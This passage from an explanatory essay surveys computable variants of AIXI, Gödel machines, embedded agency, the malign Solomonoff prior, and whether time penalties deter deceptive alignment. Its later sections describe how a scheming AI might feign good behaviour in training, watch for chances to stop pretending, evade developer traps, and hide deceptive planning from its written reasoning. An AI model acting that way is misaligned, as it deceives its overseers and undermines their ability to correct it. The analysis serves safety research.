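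Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow. AIXItl is computable for any given limits, so exact convergence would make AIXI limit computable. Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI isn't limit computable in its standard form, with an infinite future. In that case, AIXItl's behaviour can at most come close to optimal.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, objected that both of Hutter's algorithms search for proofs in a fixed way and so always have the same slowdown, which he put at typically far more than 10^1000. He proposed a machine that can rewrite its own proof searcher.

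A Gödel machine starts with any problem solver, which could be AIXItl, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, its goal and whatever is known about the environment. They can include the assumption that the environment comes from the speed prior. The searcher looks for a change to the code and a proof that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the change, which can replace any part of the software.

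Schmidhuber calls every such change globally optimal. Leaving the code as it is means continuing to search, so the expected utility of leaving it already accounts for any better change the search might find later. The proof therefore shows that changing now is better than waiting, but not that the new code is the best possible program.

A Gödel machine can also find its first proofs faster than Hutter's algorithms. It uses Levin search to find programs that write proofs, rather than listing proofs by length, so it can find a long but regular proof early. It may also have less to prove. It might begin by proving that a small change makes one of its subroutines twice as fast, whereas Hutter's fastest algorithm needs a proof that a program is correct for all inputs, even when the user wants only one answer.

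Even so, it has to find the first useful proof with its original searcher, and it ignores every improvement it can't prove, much as AIXItl ignores policies that lack the required proof. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This is not convincing, since programmers constantly adopt changes based on test results, without a proof.

Recent systems have taken that approach. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Its procedure for generating improvement instructions is fixed, but *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure modifiable too. Both systems are practical because they need no proofs, but they lose Schmidhuber's guarantee that a change is better than waiting.

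### Katayama's agent without length limits

Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removed the limits on length and time. His agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), describes environments in a programming language in which every program is certain to finish, such as a typed lambda calculus. The agent therefore needs no time limit to guard against endless loops.

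There are still infinitely many environment programs, but long ones have little weight. UCAI calculates the expected reward of each action digit by digit and stops once it has enough digits to identify the best action. If two actions had exactly the same expected reward, the calculation would never end. To prevent this, Katayama changes the weights by tiny random amounts, so that ties have probability zero and the agent reaches a decision with probability 1.

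The claim in his title depends on the common misreading of AIXItl as an agent limited to environment programs of l bits and t steps. UCAI does cover more environments than such an agent would, but AIXItl judges its policies against all environment programs, including those that Katayama's language can't express. Because UCAI is computable apart from its random bits, Putnam's argument implies that there are computable environments it never learns. Neither agent is simply more powerful, since UCAI finds the best action for a smaller class of environments, while AIXItl considers every computable environment but can choose only actions that its policies can justify.

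UCAI also has to simulate environments many times in each cycle, and Katayama gives no limit on how long a decision takes. He suggests that if there is a deadline, the agent can choose at random among the actions that look best based on the digits calculated so far.

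## What limits on running time change in models of AI reasoners

AIXItl and Katayama's agent exchange actions and observations with an environment that can't affect them in any other way. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to simulate them. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, so other agents may be able to inspect its code or notice how much it is computing.

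### AIXItl inside its environment

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that AIXItl is no longer optimal in this situation. In his main example, AIXItl controls a robot carrying cargo worth $1. Another robot carries cargo worth $100 and will trade only if the first few memory registers of AIXItl's robot contain a simple program certain to drop the cargo on the next step. A few lines of fixed code can meet this condition. AIXItl can't, no matter how large its limits are or how often it plays, because it controls only the robot's output register, not the registers that hold its code.

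In his second example, which doesn't require anyone to read code, two players get 2 points each if they cooperate. One of them, a robot, can get 3 by exploiting the other, but finding out how takes a long computation that heats the robot up. The other player has a thermometer and defects if the temperature rises, which leaves both with 1 point. The robot should therefore cooperate and compute as little as possible. But AIXItl runs all its remaining policies in every cycle, so it heats up no matter what it decides and gets 1 point, while a policy that simply cooperates needs only a few steps and gets 2.

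Both examples contradict the informal claim that AIXItl is at least as good as any agent within the limits t and l, if that claim is meant to cover agents running on real machines. They don't contradict Hutter's theorem, which assumes that an agent affects its environment only through its actions.

In the discussion that followed, one participant proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine and treating each of its outputs as a new program for the robot. When the program finishes, the robot restores AIXItl from a backup. This setup could win the first game, provided nothing interferes with the backup. Connecting AIXItl's output directly to its own code would be riskier. AIXItl would start with no information about self-modification, so it would probably replace itself with a useless program before it could learn.

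In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers the heating example a poor one. He argues that if an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn their effects. If it has no such control, the game is unfair to it, though it can still learn to predict that it will heat up. This is a reasonable defence of other approximations, but not of AIXItl, which always runs the same procedure.

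Wyeth prefers the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its future actions but never predicts them.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its own actions. It has one weighted mixture of possible environments and another of possible policies, and it updates the policy mixture by observing its own actions. For each available action, it calculates the reward it would expect if it took that action and then behaved as the policy mixture predicts. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

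AIXI searches through all its possible plans in every cycle. Self-AIXI optimizes only the next action, which usually makes it act slightly better than the mixture predicted. The mixture updates on these actions, so later choices build on the improvement. In experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's, assuming mainly that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in its mixture and that its predictions about actions it doesn't take satisfy a technical condition. Wyeth objects that the paper gives no example of a mixture that meets the first assumption, and that the second comes close to assuming the conclusion. He describes an agent that wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. If it has never jumped into the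 water, it may not be sure that it would then choose to swim rather than let itself drown, so it may stay where it is forever. AIXI would plan the jump and the swim together. Wyeth proposed a clearer condition for convergence, but he has since marked his proof as broken.

Later versions meet the first assumption by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. AIXI is too complex to be one of its own hypotheses, but an agent with a reflective oracle can be. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, so this agent is also limit computable, unlike standard AIXI.

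*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to groups of agents. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself, so its own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice. An agent would defect if it treated the two choices as independent.

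None of these agents has a time limit. Wyeth now doubts that the theory of AIXI can directly address reasoning with limited resources, since an agent with unlimited computation has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. AIXItl limits how long its policies can run, but it can't decide to think less when more thinking isn't worth the resources it uses. It would need to model its own computation as part of the world to do that.

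### Hostile hypotheses in the universal prior

M includes programs that simulate entire worlds. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that intelligent beings in some of these worlds could manipulate M's predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail:

1. A short program can simulate a world with simple laws for long enough that intelligent life develops. M doesn't penalize the program for its running time.
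2. The inhabitants discover that their world is simple. They realize that a short program may be printing out some part of it, and that this output then has weight in M.
3. They simulate other civilizations and look for ones that use M to make important decisions. They then arrange the part of their world that the program might be printing so that it reproduces the data those civilizations have observed.
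4. The program predicts correctly and keeps its weight. When an important decision comes up, the inhabitants change the output to serve their own goals.

The deception arises inside the simulation, so it adds nothing to the program's length. Xu guesses that specifying a world with such inhabitants takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. These inhabitants also have an advantage over programs that just describe our world, because they can concentrate on the civilizations and decisions that matter to them. Xu's rough figures for this advantage multiply to a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits of program length.

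Michael Cohen replied to Christiano's 2016 post in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). Christiano restated his argument in a comment there, and Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't find out which part of their world the program prints, so they can only guess, however intelligent they are and however hard they try. Christiano replied that they can write their message in many places at once. He added that an honest program has a similar problem, because picking out the recordings of one particular camera on Earth takes a complicated rule.

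Would a time penalty remove such hypotheses? S_Kt treats each doubling of running time like one extra bit of length. If a hostile program runs for 10^120 steps, its penalty is log₂ 10^120, or about 399 bits. That is much more than the advantage of 30 to 40 bits. (S_Fast penalizes length twice, so there the same running time counts only as much as 200 bits of length.)

But accurate honest programs may also be slow, and only the difference between the penalties matters. Suppose the best honest program simulates our universe from the beginning and takes 10^110 steps. The hostile program's penalty is then only 33 bits larger, which is about the size of its advantage. An honest program that simulates only the relevant surroundings might take as little as 10^30 steps, which would raise the difference to 299 bits. But that program must contain a description of those surroundings, while a simulation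 of the whole universe produces them from simple laws. The description could easily take more than 299 bits, which is only about 37 bytes.

Hostile programs might also be faster than these figures suggest. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that such programs can reason abstractly about what the inhabitants of other worlds would do, instead of simulating those worlds in full. One commenter doubted this, because a program would apparently still have to simulate the inhabitants to learn what message they would send.

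The worry also arises without distant civilizations. A fast approximate model of physics is long because it contains many shortcuts. A program that contains only the basic laws and an intelligent reasoner can be much shorter, because the reasoner can work out the shortcuts itself. The speed prior might therefore give most of its weight to programs that contain a reasoner, which might have its own goals. The usual reply is that a program should be shorter if it only does science than if it does science and later deceives. That seems right if one can specify a capable reasoner without giving it any further goals, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

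A review posted under Xu's essay argues that the problem extends beyond M to any sufficiently intelligent reasoner that favours simple explanations and, like AIXI, models its observations as coming from a separate environment. The reviewer therefore expects speed priors and neural networks to be vulnerable too.

A much steeper penalty on running time might help. *Some problems with making induction benign* mentions Christiano's example of neural networks in which no two computations share parameters. Each additional step needs its own parameters, so running time is penalized roughly as much as length. A simulation of 10^120 steps would get a penalty on the order of 10^120 bits instead of 399. But such a penalty would also rule out most useful long computations.

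### Would favouring fast programs prevent deception?

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that a time penalty would also help against deceptive alignment, in which a system with unintended goals behaves well during training so that it can pursue those goals later. They often call the penalty a "speed prior", but usually mean a penalty on computation during training, or on a circuit's size or depth, rather than Schmidhuber's prior.

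The argument is that a deceptive system has to do work that an honest one doesn't. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. The system has to work out that behaving well in training serves its goals. It has to keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending, while the developers may be setting traps for it. If it already sabotages its work during training, it also has to avoid getting caught.

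A more formal version of the argument compares three programs:

- The honest program stores the intended goal and pursues it.
- The slow deceiver stores only a very simple goal of its own. In each new situation, it works out again what its developers want and why it should comply for now.
- The fast deceiver stores both goals, along with a test for whether it is still in training.

The fast deceiver is longer and slower than the honest program, so a simplicity prior and a time penalty both favor the honest program. The slow deceiver also takes more time than the honest program but may be shorter, so which of the two gets more weight depends on how heavily the prior penalizes length relative to time.

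Carlsmith supposes, as a rough estimate, that a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and that deciding to deceive takes at least ten of them, or 0.1% of the computation. Storing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, might take at most a millionth of the network's parameters, or 0.0001%. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts a deceptive network in training more than its simpler goal helps it. But he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and he thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter among other influences on training.

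The comparison assumes that a given percentage of the computation matters about as much as the same percentage of the parameters, but S_Kt weighs them very differently. Running for 0.1% longer adds only log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits, to the penalty. In a network with a trillion parameters, a millionth of them is a million parameters, so even at one bit each, the simpler goal would save a million bits. If it saved just one bit, the deceiver would have to run more than twice as long as the honest program before S_Kt gave it less weight (more than four times as long under S_Fast). The speed prior in Schmidhuber's sense therefore does very little against a deceiver that is shorter than the honest program. The argument needs a penalty that grows in proportion to the computation used, such as a fixed penalty per step.

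How computation is measured also matters. If training limits only the maximum time per task, a deceptive program can use the leftover time when a task is easy. A penalty on average computation also counts this time.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has argued that even the fastest program might be deceptive, because it may run other programs that are not the fastest. As Xu explains, the quickest way to solve a task may be to search for a suitable neural network and then use it. Finding an especially fast network takes longer than finding one that works, so the search may save time overall by accepting a slower one. Because the time penalty applies to the total, the chosen network may still waste computation on deception. Hubinger also sketched a proof that, if a deceptive solution exists for some task in a suitable set, one can construct a task for which the smallest circuit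 is deceptive. This would refute the claim that minimal circuits are always honest, but it does not show how common deceptive ones are.

Strong time penalties can also make a system less useful. In the extreme case, the fastest program that fits the training data may be a table of memorized answers, which doesn't help with new inputs. A penalty on circuit depth doesn't always favor memorization. Looking up one of n entries takes a depth of about log n, while a circuit that outputs the last bit of its input has a fixed depth. Carlsmith points out that some ways of restricting computation come close to using less capable models. Using less capable models would also reduce the risk of deception, but developers would be reluctant to do it.

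### Do these priors describe neural networks?

A more basic objection is that none of this theory applies to neural networks. Training adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure and size the designers have already chosen, rather than searching through programs of different lengths and running times. A standard network takes the same number of steps per output whatever its parameters are, so a time penalty can't favour one set of parameters over another.

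Hubinger replies that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size. But the theorems about M and the speed prior depend on programs of every length, so they don't automatically hold under that restriction. As Sterkenburg notes, researchers regularly invoke Solomonoff induction to help explain deep learning, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the connection in its title. But a language model is computable, so by Putnam's argument it can't share M's guarantee of learning every computable pattern.

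Part of the argument against deception doesn't depend on a prior over programs. If a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, any steps it uses for deception are unavailable for the task. If the network performs worse as a result, training will tend to select against deception. But if the task leaves computation to spare, the network can use it for deception without performing worse.

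The objection is weaker for models that reason in text before they answer. Such a model performs a similar amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), but it can write more or fewer tokens. Its running time therefore depends on what it has learned, so training can penalize long running times. Some developers already reward shorter reasoning to save computation. If a model uses 50 of its 5,000 reasoning tokens to plan a deception, a fixed penalty per token raises its total penalty by about 1%. S_Kt would add only about 0.014 bits.

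A model that writes less is not necessarily less deceptive, though. It may do some of the planning in the computation behind each token, which doesn't lengthen the text. Carlsmith also notes that a model with some form of memory might not have to reason afresh each time about whether to deceive. A length penalty could then remove the written reasoning that would have revealed the deception but leave the deception in place. Testing whether the penalty reduces deception would require training otherwise identical models with and without it and comparing their behavior in situations that appear unmonitored.
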